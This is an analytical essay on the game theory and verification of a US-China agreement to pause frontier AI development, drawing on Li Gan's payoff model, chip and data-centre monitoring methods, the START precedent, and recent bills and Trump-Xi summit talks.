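In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), gives the AI race payoffs of this kind. Two states each choose to restrain their AI programme or continue it. Survival is worth 1 point to a state, and strategic control is worth another 4. If only one state continues, it gets all the control. Otherwise, they share it equally. A state loses 0.8 points by continuing and 0.2 by restraining. A catastrophe wipes out the points for survival and control, and Gan puts its chance at 10 per cent if both restrain, 20 per cent if one continues and 40 per cent if both do.

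When both restrain, each state therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 points on average. The table shows the first state's result in each case. Gan uses only the first set of risks, and the other two columns apply the same formula to higher risks.

| What the states do | Gan's risks | 40% if either continues | 90% if either continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the first continues | 3.2 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
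| Only the rival continues | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Both continue | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

With Gan's risks, the first state does better by continuing, whether its rival restrains (3.2 against 2.5) or continues (1.0 against 0.6). The same is true for the rival, so both continue and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both restrained.

At a risk of 40 per cent, each state should continue only if it expects its rival to. At 90 per cent, each does best to hold back, whatever its rival does, because control is worth little to a state that will probably not survive to use it. With these payoffs, a state no longer gains by cheating on a rival that holds back once the risk reaches 34 per cent, and no longer gains by joining a race once it reaches 70 per cent.

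Both governments have to hold this belief. If one puts the risk at 90 per cent and the other accepts Gan's lower figures, the first holds back and the second continues. The first then faces the danger it wanted to avoid, with no control over it.

### How long a state has to answer a secret advance

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring can sustain an agreement if a state that discovers cheating still has time to respond. Gan asks how long that time is and how it changes during a pause, and presents the answer as a test for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Under Plan A, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, companies train models only in data centres that inspectors have audited.

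AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind the leader and at first makes 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas left to pick up as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader has that long to notice and start again.

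In a joint pause, both states stop work on more capable AI systems, but under the model's assumptions they keep installing chips and their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more chips and catches up faster. The gap between the two states' AI systems hasn't changed, but there is less time to respond.

A state gets 2.5 points for complying, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1.0 if its rival discovers the cheating in time and the race resumes. A 32 per cent chance of discovery in time is therefore enough to remove the incentive to cheat. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which costs more. At the cost Gan assumes, the two states would pay for inspections that find a secret project in 18 months on average, but no faster.

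| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Average months inspectors can take to find it | Is the agreement worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | No |

The agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, after which a state that cheated could not catch up before the planned restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would never sign. With a two-month delay in responding, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. If the states also verified that the follower was doing as much safety research as the leader, it would last until month 25.5.

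An agreement between close rivals is harder to sustain. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, then from the start it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would not be worth signing at the assumed cost.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Gan doesn't simulate Plan A, but does simulate a 72-month pause in a variant with slower AI progress, and the agreement still holds for only about 19 months. On these assumptions, Plan A would fail unless monitoring became much cheaper or the states found other ways to gain time. They could, for example, limit chip production as well as training, because the time to respond shrinks only if compute keeps growing.

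A long pause would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe if states kept to it. In Gan's scenario, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a 12-month joint pause lowers this to 27 per cent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 per cent. These figures assume that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other's project. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

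The figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast, because Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also only illustrative. In the model, a state loses once its rival's secret project overtakes it. But in the 36-month example, the leader still reaches the final level of AI first after the planned restart, so the follower gains nothing by cheating if only finishing first matters.

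In other ways the model may be too optimistic. A 32 per cent chance of discovery deters a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To cut its chance of success to 5 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find a secret project in four months on average. This would require four and a half times as much monitoring as the two states would pay for.

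Great fear of a race can also weaken an agreement. When Gan puts the scenario's own 80 per cent risk into the game, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the leader's threat believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. However, the leader in Gan's game can only race or wait. MIRI's draft treaty also allows sanctions or sabotage, which would let a frightened government punish cheating without racing.

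### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors would need to confirm that each data centre did the declared work and nothing else, that this work obeyed the rules, and that there were no undeclared large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check such things. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

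| Method | What it could detect | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which models, code and data a chip ran | Some chips have them, but attackers can probably get around them |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Needs development, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with repeat runs of declared work | Large amounts of undeclared computing at a known site | Needs development and perhaps millions of sensors |
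| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence agencies | Any violation, including hidden sites | Agencies exist already |

Monitoring built into the chips would give the clearest view of what a cluster is doing, but it is hard to trust. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so fixing one may mean replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Sensors outside the chips avoid some of these problems and can be fitted to existing machines, but they are less precise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)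 develops one such approach, which records network traffic as evidence of what a cluster did.

Ordinary inspections are available now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists visits to count chips as an established method and video inspections as relatively established. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspections as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples throughout the chips' lives, from factory to destruction, to make sure that nobody has moved large numbers to a secret site.

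Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each person on a secret project of that size had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 per cent. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. They will also fall if AI takes over more of the research, although people would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

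Satellite images can reveal large data centres, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and factories also draw megawatts around the clock.

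If a government tried to hide a site, inspectors could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one with 100,000 would be hard to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million AI chips might remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced all the owners they could.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about two and a half years to match a 90-day training run on 100,000. The follower in Gan's model catches up quickly because it secretly restarts its whole existing programme, which would be much harder to hide. So while frontier training needs so many chips, a secret project would struggle to be both fast and well hidden. Better methods would weaken this protection, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips cannot prevent a state from developing such methods in small secret data centres and using them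 there.

### START and closed military sites

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they signed the START treaty in 1991, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's bases. According to Baker and colleagues, the two countries told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker. The host's staff accompanied foreign inspectors throughout their visits. According to a 1989 US government assessment cited by Gan, detecting a violation was not enough, because officials also had to judge whether it mattered and have a response ready in time.

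START's successor, New START, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The two treaties show that rivals can verify limits for years, but China was not a party to either, so they provide little evidence about whether it would accept American inspectors.

Critics often object that armed forces would keep their own AI sites closed to inspectors. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country. Gan's model includes only the money spent on monitoring, not this danger.

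Inspectors visited missile bases under START, so military sites need not stay closed to a rival. But they could count missiles without learning how they worked, and counting chips would not show whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Baker and colleagues propose secure computers that would test the models and report little more than whether they passed. The inspecting country would supply the machines, and the host would control what information left the room. Nobody has yet shown that this would satisfy two hostile armies. A simpler option for the most secret sites would be to let inspectors confirm that no large cluster of AI chips was there, but a government would then have to keep its military AI at sites it was willing to open.

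### The bills in Washington and London

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, Del Schlangen explains in Reason, a libertarian magazine. These include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. In their press release, the sponsors attribute both abilities to today's models. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have, and notes that it would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

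Schlangen's reading of the wording is persuasive. The bill would forbid people to possess such a system as well as to develop, fund or deploy it. If Muse Spark Open had one of the listed traits, the accountants could be breaking the law by keeping the copy on their Macs. Such a ban on possession would be much closer to drug prohibition than a cap on training is. The sponsors could fix this by exempting existing models or by replacing the list of traits with a measurable limit.

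In November, Casar talked about a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he hoped some Republicans might support. If the original bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Alex Sobel proposed an emergency shutdown power in Britain, but the government has rejected the idea. The power would have applied only within the country, so it could not have reassured the United States or China that the other would keep an agreement.

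### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Chinese state media each saw the proposed AI slowdown as a trick that would help the other side. Trump called proposals for guard-rails on AI a "SICK conspiracy" that would benefit only China, The Week reports. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" because the plan would also restrict Chinese access to technology.

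Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

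Gan's results suggest the opposite, because a leader with a large advantage has the most time to respond to cheating and so needs the least monitoring. If Trump waits until China has nearly caught up, an agreement will be harder to enforce. His objection to openness would still apply if inspections revealed the methods behind the American lead.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.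 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI.) At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The Chinese government sounds more open to cooperation. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This statement does not commit China to training less capable models or admitting inspectors. The Week cites a CNN journalist's view that, as of September, China had given no sign it would match an American slowdown.

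So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit training. These steps resemble the early stages of MIRI's plan. But the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs are the main business left over from Shenzhen.
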